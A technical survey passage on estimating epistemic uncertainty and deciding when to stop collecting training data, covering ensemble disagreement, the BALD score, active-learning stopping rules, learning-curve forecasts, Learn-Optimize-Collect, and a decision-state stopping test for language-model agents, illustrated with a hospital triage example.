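An ensemble's disagreement also depends on the training method. Young proves that with one method the disagreement shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same, and that with another it depends on the networks' random starting weights.

The first proof uses the earlier example of adult data and a question about a child, where the true epistemic part stays at 0.531 bits (0.368 nats). On this problem, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks. Their epistemic estimate was 0.231 nats near the start of training, but after 3,000 times as much training it was 0.00035 nats, about a thousandth of the true value. Ten repeats gave nearly the same result.

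The networks in this experiment learn from many simulated versions of the problem, half with a 90% rate of critical illness among such children and half with a 10% rate. When the input doesn't show which version applies, predicting 50% works best on average. Every network eventually learns to predict 50%, so the networks agree. In an ensemble that represented the uncertainty correctly, about half the networks would predict 90% and the rest 10%. Better training therefore makes the networks' disagreement a worse estimate of reducible uncertainty. The early value of 0.231 wasn't informative either, because it came from the random starting weights.

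This collapse affects systems that learn from many simulated or related problems. An ordinary deep ensemble trains on a single dataset and is closer to Young's other case, in which the model has more weights than training cases, so the data leave some weights undetermined.

Suppose a model multiplies each of two measurements by a weight and adds the results, and the second measurement is zero for every training patient. Training finds the first weight but never changes the second, which keeps its random starting value. If the hospital trains several of these models and applies them to a patient whose second measurement is 1, their predictions will differ by exactly as much as the second weight's starting values did. The estimated epistemic variance is therefore 0.01 if those starting values have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1 if they have a standard deviation of 1. If the hospital's actual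 uncertainty about the second weight has a standard deviation of 0.5, the correct variance is 0.25.

If α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and τ is the standard deviation of the plausible true weights, the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the true epistemic variance. Young confirmed this with ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 weights and 20 training cases. Over a wide range of α, the measured variance differed from the formula by a median of 1.9%. The measured variance matched the true epistemic variance only where α equaled τ.

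In this example, disagreement ranks patients perfectly, because the error multiplies every patient's variance by the same factor. But disagreement would still be a poor guide to when to stop. Suppose the hospital stops once the average variance falls to a tenth of its true initial value, and the 60 measurements vary independently and by similar amounts. After n cases, a fraction 1 − n/60 of the initial variance remains.

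| Scale of the starting weights | Cases collected before stopping |
|---|---|
| 0.3τ | 0 |
| τ | 54 |
| 3τ | 60 |

With the smallest scale, the ensemble's variance is 9% of the true initial value before it is trained on any data, so the hospital would stop collecting data immediately.

Earlier work cited by Young shows that the error disappears if developers draw the starting weights from the right prior and keep the training anchored to them. To do this, they need to know τ. According to Heiss and colleagues, developers usually choose the settings that affect disagreement, such as the learning rate and the starting weights, without considering disagreement.

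### The BALD score

As the coin of unknown bias showed earlier, the usual epistemic measure can be a poor forecast of how much uncertainty more data will remove, even if training introduces no errors because the model is of the right type and the updating is exact.

In active learning, this measure is called the BALD score (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). It is the mutual information I(y; θ) from the entropy decomposition, which is the expected information gain about the model's parameters from seeing the outcome y. Many researchers also interpret it as how much uncertainty about y would fall with unlimited data.

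In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues tested the second reading on tosses of a fair coin and on draws from a bell curve. They compared the BALD score with the actual long-run reduction after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, and repeated this 50 times. The score could be far off after few observations, but the error shrank with more.

The coin example shows how large the error can be. Suppose every bias is equally likely at first and the first toss is heads. The probability of heads on the next toss is then two thirds, which has an entropy of 0.918 bits. The average entropy over the possible coins is 0.721 bits, so the BALD score is 0.197 bits. But if the coin is fair, the entropy will approach 1 bit as tosses accumulate, a rise of 0.082 bits rather than a fall of 0.197. After five heads and five tails, the score is still 0.058 bits, although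 the entropy is already 1 bit, its final value for a fair coin. After 50 of each, the score is 0.007 bits. The error is largest when there are few data, which is when the decision to collect more matters most.

BALD is still useful for choosing cases. In the active-learning experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues report, choosing by BALD led to better predictions than choosing by total entropy, even though total entropy tended to be closer to the long-run reduction in uncertainty. They suggest this is because BALD tracks what the model will learn from the next observation more closely than what it will learn eventually. Choosing the next case calls for that short-term estimate, but deciding whether to fund another 400 cases requires estimating what the model will learn from all of them.

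### Choosing cases by their true uncertainty

A perfect estimate might be very useful even if current ones are poor. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, measured how useful by generating artificial images whose true class probabilities can be calculated. For each class, they trained a normalizing flow, which is an image generator that also gives the exact probability density of any image. Bayes' rule converts these densities into the true probability that an image belongs to each class. A classifier's epistemic error is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these probabilities and its own predictions, which is its extra log loss compared with predicting the true probabilities.

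One experiment on ImageNet-64, a varied collection of small images, compared three ways of choosing which images to label: at random, by the entropy of the classifier's prediction, and by true epistemic error. Choosing by true epistemic error took 47.8% fewer labels than entropy to reach the same intermediate level of performance. With equal labelling budgets, it improved accuracy 1.6 times as much. Entropy is also high for inherently ambiguous images, and labelling those teaches the classifier little. On an easier task with three classes of animal faces, all the methods ended at about 97% to 98% accuracy.

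These results concern ranking and show what a perfect separation of the two uncertainties could achieve. No real system has access to the true probabilities, and Khorasani and colleagues did not test whether an estimate, such as ensemble disagreement, would bring the same savings.

The measurements on the animal faces also show that knowing the true noise level, which is 0.012 nats in this task, isn't enough to decide when to stop collecting data. The table gives the true epistemic error of two kinds of network, neither pretrained on other images.

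| Training images | ResNet-18 | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.160 | 0.131 |
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.141 |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 0.117 |
| 40,000 | 0.026 | 0.117 |

The last 30,000 images did not reduce ViT-Base's epistemic error, which was still almost ten times the noise at the end. A rule that continues collection while the epistemic part dominates would still lead to collecting more images. A different network would have helped far more, since ResNet-18's error was less than a quarter as large with the same data. Someone deciding whether to continue needs to know how fast the error is falling, as well as how large it is.

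### Estimates compared with true regret

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, used real images that many people had labelled. One of their datasets, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 images. They treated the share of people choosing each label as its true probability. This let them calculate the regret of a model's prediction on each image, meaning the prediction's expected loss minus that of the best possible prediction.

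They then scored fourteen methods on how well their epistemic estimates ranked images by regret, and compared this test with three that researchers commonly use instead. Out-of-distribution detection tests whether uncertainty is higher on unfamiliar kinds of images. Active learning tests whether labelling the most uncertain images improves the model. Selective prediction tests whether the model makes fewer errors if it abstains when it is uncertain.

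Two of these tests, active learning and out-of-distribution detection, were almost no help in finding which methods identify regret. On CIFAR-10H, the methods' ranking by regret had a correlation of only 0.18 with their ranking by active learning, and 0.18 or 0.04 with their ranking by out-of-distribution detection, depending on how unfamiliar the other images were. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 unrelated ones. A hospital that chose a method because it detects unfamiliar patients well might therefore get one that is poor at showing where the model's predictions could improve.

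Selective prediction agreed with the regret ranking much better, with a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10H. Paplhám and colleagues attribute this to the data, because a method can do well on both tests without separating the two uncertainties when a model's total error and regret are highest on the same images. On one dataset of tree photographs, where total error and regret differed more, the correlation was 0.25.

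A good separation could have helped on that dataset and on one of pigs. Paplhám and colleagues looked for the best combination of each method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates and compared it with the better estimate alone. They measured how far each fell short of the best possible trade-off between coverage, total error and regret, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than chance. In the median over methods, combining the estimates reduced the shortfall by only 9% for the trees and 4% for the pigs, to 0.28 and 0.40 respectively. The estimates were much better than chance, but combining them improved little on using the better one alone.

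In the same study, the true aleatoric and epistemic values on CIFAR-10H have a correlation of 0.87, because the model errs most on ambiguous images. Correct estimates would therefore be correlated too, so a high correlation between a method's two estimates is not a sign that it fails to separate them, although other researchers had taken it as one.

One result conflicts with the saving on ImageNet-64. When Paplhám and colleagues chose images to label by their true regret, the model generally improved less than when they chose by standard scores such as entropy. On most of the datasets where they could test this, true regret did no better than random choice. They point out that regret measures how wrong the model is on one image, but the benefit of a label depends on how much it improves the model on all the others. An image of a very unusual patient may have high regret, but labelling it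 will help with few other patients. Khorasani and colleagues also chose images by their individual errors, yet found a large benefit. The two studies used different images, networks and amounts of noise, and neither shows which of these differences explains the conflict.

Regret also depends on the decision. In an example from the paper, the true probability of a cat is 0.9 and the model predicts 0.55. The regret is 0.29 nats under logarithmic loss, but zero if the model only has to pick the more likely animal. On CIFAR-10H, rankings of the methods by regret under different losses had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44.

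### Attempts at a better separation

JUCAL, the method that Heiss and colleagues propose, corrects the two parts of an ensemble's uncertainty separately. The usual correction, temperature scaling, makes the averaged prediction more or less confident with a single constant. JUCAL has two. If fₘ is the output of network m before conversion to probabilities, and f̄ is the average over the networks, it replaces fₘ with

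[f̄ + c₂(fₘ − f̄)] / c₁

A larger c₁ makes every network less confident, which raises the aleatoric part. A larger c₂ moves the networks further apart, which raises the epistemic part. Developers choose the pair that assigns the highest probability to the outcomes of held-out cases.

With ensembles of 50 networks, JUCAL gave a lower log loss than temperature scaling or no correction on both versions of all six text datasets mentioned earlier. Ensembles of five networks with JUCAL beat ensembles of 50 without it on most datasets. JUCAL also improved the ranking of cases by uncertainty, which temperature scaling hardly changes.

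These are good results for the total prediction, but they don't show that the level of the epistemic part is right. Suppose two networks put a patient's risk at 0.3 and 0.7, which makes the epistemic part 0.12 bits. Setting c₂ to 2 changes the risks to 0.16 and 0.84 and raises the epistemic part to 0.38 bits. The average risk is 0.5 in both cases, so this patient's outcome can't show which value of c₂ is better. Only patients whose average risk changes with c₂ provide evidence about it. Heiss and colleagues say more research is needed on how to interpret the scale of the two parts across datasets before the estimates can guide data collection.

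JUCAL also can't create disagreement among networks that all make the same error, because fₘ − f̄ is then zero and c₂ has no effect. If the held-out cases are all adults, they contain no evidence about how much the networks should disagree on children.

Other methods deal with the shared error more directly. Jiménez and colleagues describe one that trains a second model to predict the first model's errors on held-out cases. Because those errors are measured against real outcomes, they include errors that all the networks share. But the second model predicts the total error, so finding the reducible part still requires knowing how much of the total is noise. With images, several labels for the same image can show how much is noise. A hospital observes only one outcome for each triage patient, so it can't measure the noise this way. It can, however, train the model on half of its cases and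 then on all of them, and measure how much the error on held-out patients falls, which doesn't require separating the two uncertainties.

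## Benchmark tests of rules for ending data collection

Developers can also decide when to stop collecting training data without separating reducible from irreducible uncertainty. They can check whether new labels still change the model, or forecast how many more cases they need to reach a target. Researchers have tested both approaches on datasets whose labels they already had, so they could see what they would have lost by stopping under each rule.

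### Four signals that labelling can stop

Most stopping rules for training data come from active learning. A typical run starts with a few labelled cases and a large pool of unlabelled ones. The system trains on the labelled cases, selects the pool cases it rates as most informative, gets labels for them and retrains. After each round, a stopping rule checks whether a calculated quantity meets a condition. The quantity may be the remaining uncertainty, the stability of the predictions, the estimated accuracy, or a bound on how much the error can have changed.

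Entropy-MCS uses the model's remaining uncertainty to decide when to stop labelling. After each round, the model predicts class probabilities for every unlabelled case, and labelling ends once the highest entropy among these predictions is 0.01 or less. For the triage model, every remaining patient's estimated risk would have to be below about 0.1% or above about 99.9%. If patients with identical records sometimes deteriorate and sometimes recover, a well-trained model will never meet this condition. A rule could use only the epistemic part of the uncertainty, but estimates of that part are often badly wrong. In *When, Where, How*, a threshold on information gain hardly helped.

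Stabilizing Predictions measures how much the model's answers still change:

1. The developer picks a "stop set" of cases from the pool, which need no labels.
2. After each round, the last few versions of the model each predict a class for every case in the stop set.
3. For each pair of versions, the developer calculates Cohen's kappa, which is (p − q)/(1 − q), where p is the share of cases on which the two agree and q is the share on which they would agree by chance.
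4. Labelling ends when the average kappa reaches 0.99.

If each version flags a tenth of patients as critical, the chance agreement q is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. Two versions must then agree on at least 99.82% of patients, which allows fewer than two disagreements per 1,000. But two versions that make the same errors can agree on every patient.

The Minimum Expected Error rule estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. For each unlabelled case, it subtracts the probability of the most likely class from 1. It averages the results over the pool and stops labelling when the average is 0.01 or less. If 900 patients have an estimated risk of 2% and 100 have a risk of 30%, the expected error is 0.048, which is above the threshold. If those risks are correct, more labels can't lower them, so labelling continues until the pool is empty. The rule also stops labelling too soon when the model is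 overconfident.

*Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability* (Ishibashi and Hino, 2021) proposes a rule that works with any Bayesian model and stops when one more label can change the expected error on new cases by no more than the label costs. The rule compares the distribution over models before and after the latest label and calculates an upper limit on the change in error. For an error between 0 and 1, a simple limit of this kind is √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. A divergence of 0.0002 nats limits the change to one percentage point. *Stopping criterion for active learning based on deterministic generalization bounds* (2020) combines a limit of this type with a statistical test. Neither rule needs test data. However, many labels can have a large combined effect even if each has a small one. For example, 1,000 labels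 that each lower the error by 0.001 percentage points lower it by one point in total.

### Thirteen rules compared by cost

In *Hitting the Target*, Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021) compared 13 rules on nine datasets of 3,190 to 58,509 cases, including spam emails and smartphone sensor readings. The classifiers were linear support vector machines, random forests and a small neural network. Each run started with about ten labelled cases, added ten per round, and kept half of the dataset for testing. They repeated every experiment 30 times with different random splits.

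They scored each rule by the combined cost of mistakes and labels:

C = (1 − a)mn + jl

Here a is the model's accuracy when labelling stops, m is the cost of a mistake, n is the number of predictions the model will make in its lifetime, j is the number of labels, and l is the cost of each label. The table shows when some of the rules stopped labelling with support vector machines.

| Signal | Rule | When it stopped |
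|---|---|---|
| Remaining uncertainty | Entropy-MCS | On only one of the nine datasets |
| Remaining uncertainty | Overall Uncertainty (uncertainty across the whole pool) | Late, after accuracy had levelled off |
| Remaining uncertainty | Variance Model (falling variance of the uncertainty) | Early, while accuracy was still rising fast |
| Stability | Stabilizing Predictions | Close to where accuracy levelled off |
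| Stability | Classification Change (no prediction in the pool changes) | Close to that point, but somewhat later |
| Estimated accuracy | Minimum Expected Error | Late |
| Estimated accuracy | OracleAcc-MCS (accuracy on the newest batch) | Erratically |

The two rules based on stability did best overall. Stabilizing Predictions usually cost the least when the costs of labels and mistakes were roughly balanced. Classification Change and Overall Uncertainty did best when labels were cheap relative to mistakes, and the rules that stop early did best when labels were expensive. The comparison did not include the rules by Ishibashi and Hino, which require particular kinds of model.

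Pullar-Strecker and colleagues also worked through two examples. In the first, a model classifies 336,000 mammograms, each mistake costs $10,742 and each label costs $13.60. A percentage point of accuracy is therefore worth $36 million, or about 2.7 million labels. Labelling every case in the largest of the nine datasets would pay for itself if it raised accuracy by just over 0.02 percentage points. The stopping rules that ranked highest were Minimum Expected Error, Overall Uncertainty and Classification Change. In the second example, an advertiser makes 2,000 predictions, each mistake costs $20 and each label costs $1. A percentage point of accuracy is worth only 400 labels, and the two stability rules ranked highest.

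The mammogram costs come from insurance payouts, and the calculation assumes that half of all mistakes are false alarms and that false alarms cost nothing. A hospital would need separate rates for missed patients and false alarms, because a system may still miss too many patients even when the rule stops data collection at the right point for overall accuracy.

The ranking also changed with the classifier. With neural networks, OracleAcc-MCS replaced Stabilizing Predictions as the best rule at balanced costs, partly because Stabilizing Predictions never stopped on one dataset. To find out which rule suits its data, the hospital would have to collect the extra labels that the rule is supposed to save.

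Newer rules still require a judgement about whether more accuracy is worth the cost of more labels. *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026) proposes stopping when the number of labelled examples per class exceeds 50 times their effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the examples vary. Beyond this threshold, further labels added less than 0.2% to accuracy, but a 0.2% difference among 100,000 patients is 200 mistakes.

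*Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (2026) tested three stopping rules for wildlife surveys in which people check a species detector's output. Cautious thresholds used more of the budget, while loose ones ended the review before the ecological conclusions had settled. A low R-hat, a common sign that a fitting procedure has converged, indicated that a fitted model was usable, but more labels could still change its conclusions. The paper recommends treating stopping as a decision problem instead of a convergence check.

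Benchmarks also tend to assume that every label takes the same effort. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning with language models, notes that traditional stopping rules make this assumption too. According to *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), an expert can confirm a clear animal call in seconds but may need to analyze an ambiguous one at length, and active learning often selects the ambiguous ones. A method that halves the number of labels might therefore save much less than half the work.

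### Why chosen cases give a biased estimate of accuracy

The cases that active learning selects are a poor sample for measuring whether a model is accurate enough to stop collecting data. Suppose a tenth of the pool is hard, and the model is right about 60% of the hard cases and 98% of the others. Its accuracy on the whole pool is 94.2%, but if four fifths of the newest batch are hard cases, its accuracy on that batch is only 67.6%. Testing the model on the batch again after training on it would overestimate its accuracy.

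The bias can also change direction during a run. In *Efficient Biological Data Acquisition Through Inference Set Design* (2024), Neporozhnii, Roy and colleagues trained a model on images of handwritten digits after shuffling the labels of all the sixes, eights and nines. For about the first 20 batches, the system mostly selected images with shuffled labels, and its accuracy on each new batch was lower than with random selection. Once it had used up those images, its accuracy was higher. Accuracy on a separate test set levelled off early and hardly differed between the two methods.

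A random test set avoids the bias but uses up labels. Estimating an accuracy of 94% to within two percentage points takes about 540 random cases, which may be more than active learning needs for training. Choosing between models can take even more. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) tested three stopping rules for certifying which of several models is best on a given pool. Across six datasets with 12 conditions each, the rules needed an average of 99%, 90% and 85% of all the labels.

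### Inference set design

Neporozhnii and colleagues found a task for which the bias is useful. A drug company wants a result for every compound in a fixed library. It can test some in the laboratory and use a model to predict the rest. If it tests the compounds that are hard for the model to predict, the model predicts only the easy ones. The researchers call this inference set design.

The hospital could use the same method to add diagnoses to 10,000 old records. It sets a target accuracy for the whole list, counting every diagnosis entered by a clerk as correct, and then proceeds as follows:

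1. It trains a model on the records that clerks have labelled so far.
2. It selects the batch of remaining records about which the model is least confident, and clerks label them.
3. It compares the model's earlier predictions for this batch with the clerks' labels to get the batch accuracy μ.
4. It calculates a lower limit α, which is the smallest accuracy a for which μ ln(μ/a) + (1 − μ) ln[(1 − μ)/(1 − a)] is at most ln(1/δ)/N, where N is the batch size and δ is the accepted chance of error.
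5. It stops if the labelled records plus α times the remaining records, divided by the total, exceeds the target. Otherwise it retrains the model and repeats the process.

Suppose the target is 98%, each batch has 1,000 records and δ is 5%. If the model is right about 98% of each batch, α is 96.7% and the hospital can stop after 4,000 labels, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.967 is just above 0.98. If the model is right about only 90%, α is 87.5% and clerks must label 9,000 records.

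The guarantee depends on the model being weakly calibrated, meaning that its more confident predictions are at least as likely to be right as its less confident ones. Each record in the batch is then no more likely to be predicted correctly than any remaining record. Expected accuracy on the batch therefore can't exceed expected accuracy on the rest, so the batch gives a cautious estimate of accuracy on the rest.

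The 5% chance of error applies to a single check, but the rule checks after every batch, so the overall chance of error can exceed 5%, as with repeated significance tests. Dividing the 5% among ten planned checks would lower α from 96.7% to 96.2% in the example and require one more batch. Neporozhnii and colleagues also assume that the labels contain no errors, but laboratory results and diagnoses often do.

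In the classification experiments, the models were weakly calibrated, and accuracy was above the target when the rule ended data collection. The reduction in labelling varied widely. On a set of 134,000 small molecules, the system reached nearly 100% accuracy after labelling 30% of them. On a private dataset of cell images covering about 100,000 compounds, it reached its 98% target only after about 80% of the labelling. On a similar public dataset with 1,674 compounds, active selection was hardly better than random selection, probably because the model had too little data to learn the task.

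The hospital can't use this method to decide when the triage model is ready. The method works because people label the hard cases on the list, but a triage model has to make its own predictions about hard cases among future patients.

### Forecasting how many cases a target requires

For a model that will face new cases, developers often fit a learning curve to its past performance. A common form is

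error = a·n^(−b) + c

where n is the number of training cases, b is the speed of learning, a sets the size of the removable error, and c is the floor that the error approaches as n grows. The hospital can train the model on subsets of its data, measure the error at each size, fit the curve and read off the number of cases needed for a target.

The forecast is very sensitive to c. Suppose the triage model's error rate is 12% with 1,000 training cases and 10% with 2,000. The table shows the results if the error rate with 4,000 cases is 8.5%, 8.6% or 8.7%. The last column gives the number of training cases that minimises the combined cost of mistakes and labels, assuming the model will serve 100,000 patients and a mistake costs as much as ten labels.

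| Error with 4,000 cases | Floor c | Cases needed for 7% error | Cases needed for 6% error | Cases that minimise total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 4.0% | 10,600 | 28,200 | 11,900 |
| 8.6% | 5.3% | 14,800 | 87,800 | 10,300 |
| 8.7% | 6.3% | 28,400 | Impossible | 9,000 |

A difference of 0.2 percentage points in one measurement determines whether the 6% target requires 28,200 cases or is out of reach. With 2,000 test patients, the standard error of an 8.6% error rate is about 0.6 points. Using the same test patients for every training size would cancel some of this error, but the hospital would still know little about c.

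The number of cases that minimises total cost changes much less, because it depends on how fast the error is falling, and the three curves fall at similar rates near the data. At 4,000 cases, one more case would prevent between 0.38 and 0.47 mistakes among the 100,000 patients, depending on which curve is right. On all three curves, each further case helps less than the last, so the hospital can stop when the next case is no longer worth its cost. It doesn't have to know where the error will level off unless someone has set a target.

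*Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small error in predicted accuracy can lead to a large error in the estimated data requirement. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the model needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. Two fitted curves were both within 6% of the true accuracy at that size, but one gave an estimate of 580,000 images and the other 3 million.

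The floor c includes both the noise in the outcomes and the error that remains because the model can't represent the true pattern or its training can't find it, such as the error that remained for one network in the experiment on animal faces. Even a precise estimate of c would therefore not measure aleatoric uncertainty alone. A flat curve is a reason for the hospital to stop buying this kind of data for this model, but a different model or a new measurement might still lower the error.

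### Learn-Optimize-Collect

Mahmood and colleagues propose a method, Learn-Optimize-Collect, that takes the uncertainty of the forecast into account. The developer has a target score, a fixed number of rounds in which to collect data, a cost c for each case and a penalty P for missing the target at the end. (This c is a price, not the floor of the learning curve.) The method has four steps:

1. Train the model on subsets of the current data and record the scores.
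2. Resample these scores 500 times and fit a learning curve to each resample. Each curve gives an estimate of the number of cases needed, and together they give F(q), the probability that q cases will be enough.
3. Choose the amounts for all remaining rounds that minimise the expected cost of collection plus the expected penalty.
4. Collect the amount for the next round, retrain the model and repeat until it reaches the target or the rounds run out.

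With a single round and q₀ cases already in hand, the method minimises

c(q − q₀) + P[1 − F(q)]

Suppose the hospital has 4,000 cases and estimates that it needs 15,000, with a standard deviation of 3,000 on that estimate. Each additional case costs 1 unit and missing the target costs 100,000 units. If the hospital uses simple extrapolation, it stops at 15,000 cases and has a 50% chance of missing the target, so its expected cost is 11,000 + 50,000 = 61,000 units. The best choice is to stop at about 21,800 cases, which leaves a 1.1% chance of missing the target and has an expected cost of about 19,000 units.

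Mahmood and colleagues tested Learn-Optimize-Collect on six image datasets with one, three or five rounds of collection, for a total of 18 settings. Simple extrapolation missed more than 30% of the targets in 15 settings, while Learn-Optimize-Collect missed fewer than 10% in 11. In the table, overspending is the extra cost of data compared with the smallest sufficient amount, averaged over the runs that met their targets.

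| Dataset and number of rounds | Targets missed by extrapolation | Targets missed by Learn-Optimize-Collect | Overspending by Learn-Optimize-Collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1 | 99% | 37% | 49% |
| ImageNet, 5 | 56% | 2% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 86% | 29% | 3% |
| BDD100K (driving scenes), 1 | 77% | 12% | 203% |
| BDD100K (driving scenes), 5 | 23% | 0% | 35% |

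Both methods did better with more rounds, because they could refit the curve closer to the target. Learn-Optimize-Collect has an advantage partly because it deliberately collects more data than the forecast. The tests strongly encouraged this, since the penalty for missing a target equaled the cost of 1 million to 100 million images, depending on the dataset. Changing the penalty by a few orders of magnitude made little difference on most datasets.

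The method was less reliable when it had to choose between two kinds of data with different prices. In one single-round setting, it spent about 43 times the necessary amount on average, even excluding the most extreme 1% of results.

In another experiment, researchers trained a classifier on 99 kinds of object and then had to add beavers, for which they had no images. They planned the first purchase using the learning curve for dolphins. With one round of purchases, this plan missed 8% of the targets, compared with 89% for extrapolation, but it cost more than twice the necessary amount. A hospital with data only on adults could likewise use the curve for a similar group of patients to plan its first batch of data on children, and then refit it.

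All these tests simulated data collection, taking the score from a learning curve measured beforehand. The model could also reach every target with the full dataset. In the triage example, the hospital doesn't know whether an error of 6% is possible, but Learn-Optimize-Collect assumes that it is.

### Rare, severe errors

In these benchmarks, developers could often stop labelling well before the pool ran out and lose little average accuracy. But rare errors barely affect average accuracy. The test sets used by Pullar-Strecker and colleagues had about 1,600 to 29,000 cases. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases would appear, on average, about 0.2 times in the smallest and three times in the largest. A rule that stopped before the model had learned to avoid this failure would get almost the same score as one that stopped afterwards. Weighting such failures more heavily in the cost formula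 doesn't help if the test set contains none.

Rules that search for failures directly can also stop before finding them all. AdaStop (2026) stops labelling test cases when the share of recent cases that reveal a fault falls below the cost of a label divided by the value of finding a fault. On three image datasets, it saved 70% to 91% of the labelling budget but found only 65% to 84% of the faults. A variant that stops after 50 cases in a row without a fault had the best net value. If 1% of the selected cases reveal a fault, a run of 50 will contain none about 60% of the time.

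A different weakness of inference set design is that the model may be wrong with high confidence about a rare disease that looks like a common harmless one. The system will then leave those patients until last, so the errors won't show up in the batches it labels. A check of whether accuracy rises with confidence could miss such a small group.

*Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (Liu, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses active learning with a simulator to estimate how often a power grid becomes unstable after a fault, in cases where the probability is below 1%. The method starts with about 50 simulations and fits a Gaussian process to the stability margin, which measures how close the grid came to failing. The Gaussian process then predicts the margin for about 100,000 possible combinations of load, wind and sun. In each round,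 the method simulates the ten combinations whose predicted margins are closest to zero relative to their uncertainty. It stops when the estimated probability of instability has varied by no more than 2% over five rounds, or after 40 rounds.

The method needed at most a few hundred simulations and identified unstable cases more accurately than a neural network trained on about ten times as many. Because every simulation gives a margin, the method can find the dangerous region before any simulation fails. The hospital's records show only whether a patient deteriorated, and the hospital has no simulator to create the patients its model is most likely to miss.

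## Simulation studies of systems that choose actions

The benchmarks so far judged models by their predictions. Suppose the hospital now wants a system that chooses treatments, such as the amount of fluid to give a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital's records show what happened after the dose the doctor gave, but not what would have happened to the patient after a different dose. Each dose also changes the patient's condition, so a system that treats patients differently from the doctors may produce conditions missing from the records.

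Whether the hospital has enough data therefore depends on support, the range of situations and actions in the data. A system that only predicts goes outside its support when the patients change, such as when a model trained on adults is used on a child. A system that acts can do so even if the patients stay the same, because its decisions can lead them into conditions that the data don't contain. If each decision has a 2% chance of doing this, about a third of patients will have reached such a condition after 20 decisions.

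The total number of records can be misleading. Suppose doctors gave the standard dose to 99.5% of 20,000 patients and one of four other doses to the rest. Each of those four doses then has only 25 records on average. Another 20,000 patients would add 19,900 records of the standard dose and about 25 of each alternative.

Collecting the missing records may also harm patients, because doctors may have avoided a dose for good reason. In a simulator, researchers can try every action from the same starting point without hurting anyone.

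### Collecting until no decision would change

In *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) propose a stopping test for language models that do routine work, such as customer support. In their design, a conventional program makes the recurring decisions by following a policy calculated in advance from past conversations, and the language model handles everything else. They call the combination a Bellman language model, after Richard Bellman's equation for the best move in each state.

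A decision state is the set of facts on which the next move depends. For a customer whose phone doesn't work, these are the kind of problem, whether it is fixed, whether anything prevents a fix, and which check comes next. Developers stop collecting conversations when two conditions hold:

1. New decision states have become rare. If the last n conversations contained none, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 3/n of future conversations will contain one. A limit of 2% takes 150 conversations in a row without a new state.
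2. No remaining error in the estimated probabilities is large enough to change a decision.

A theorem supports the second condition. Let b be the probability of some hidden outcome, and suppose that the expected cost of each final action is a straight line in b. If someone acts on an estimate b̂, the extra cost compared with acting on the true b is at most

|b̂ − b| × (largest difference between the slopes of any two lines)

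and it is zero unless a threshold, where the best action changes, lies between b̂ and b.

To prove this, let â be the best action at b̂ and a the best action at b. At b̂, â costs no more than a. Moving from b̂ to b changes the difference between their costs by |b̂ − b| times the difference between their slopes, so at b, â costs at most that much more than a. If no threshold lies between b̂ and b, the same action is best at both and the extra cost is zero.

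Vatsa and Eiers apply the theorem to automated testing at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. When a test of new code fails, the code may contain a real fault, or the test may have failed by chance. Once rerunning the test is no longer worthwhile, three actions remain. Here b is the probability of a real fault.

| Action | Expected cost in developer hours | Cheapest when b is |
|---|---|---|
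| Treat the failure as chance | 2b | below 0.125 |
| Ask a person to investigate | 0.25 | between 0.125 and 0.75 |
| Withdraw the new code | 1 − b | above 0.75 |

Estimating 0.3 when the truth is 0.5 wastes no time. Estimating 0.8 when the truth is 0.7 is a smaller error, but it wastes three minutes, because Mozilla withdraws the code and can expect to lose 0.3 hours, when an investigation would have lost 0.25. The slopes are 2, 0 and −1, a range of 3, so the theorem's limit for this error of 0.1 is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes.

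Suppose 30 of 100 past failures of one kind were real faults. The 95% interval for b is about 0.21 to 0.39. Investigating is the best choice throughout that interval, so more records are unlikely to change the decision. If only 12 of the 100 were real faults, the interval is about 0.06 to 0.18, which includes the threshold of 0.125, so more records could change the decision.

Taken literally, the second condition can require far too much data. With an estimate of 0.12, the interval excludes the threshold only after about 16,000 failures. But if b really is 0.12, choosing the wrong side of the threshold wastes only 36 seconds per failure, or ten hours over 1,000 future failures. The developer should compare that loss with the cost of the extra data, as in the EVSI calculation.

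### The telecom result and its limits

Vatsa and Eiers checked the first condition on a simulated telecom help desk in which language models also play the customers. They counted 69 decision states in 1,721 training conversations, and the last 179 added none. The upper limit on the share of conversations that reach a new state is therefore 3/179, or 1.7%. Two of the 965 test conversations (0.2%) reached a new state.

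This result depends on how the developers define a state. When Vatsa and Eiers counted every combination of checks made so far, they found 2,664 different records, and 59 of the last 100 conversations still added new ones. A developer could make the first condition easier to meet just by describing situations more coarsely. If conversations in the same state never differ by more than ε in the expected cost of finishing after a given move, then choosing moves by state adds at most 2ε to the expected cost per decision. However, developers can't determine ε by counting states.

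In the telecom simulation, the states contained enough information to make good decisions. The program used them to solve 90 of 114 tasks without a language model, while a small language model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 31 by itself. The two together solved 102. They still solved 97 when the program made its checks in random order, so errors in the estimated probabilities can't have mattered much. The telecom result is therefore good evidence for the first condition but provides little evidence about the second.

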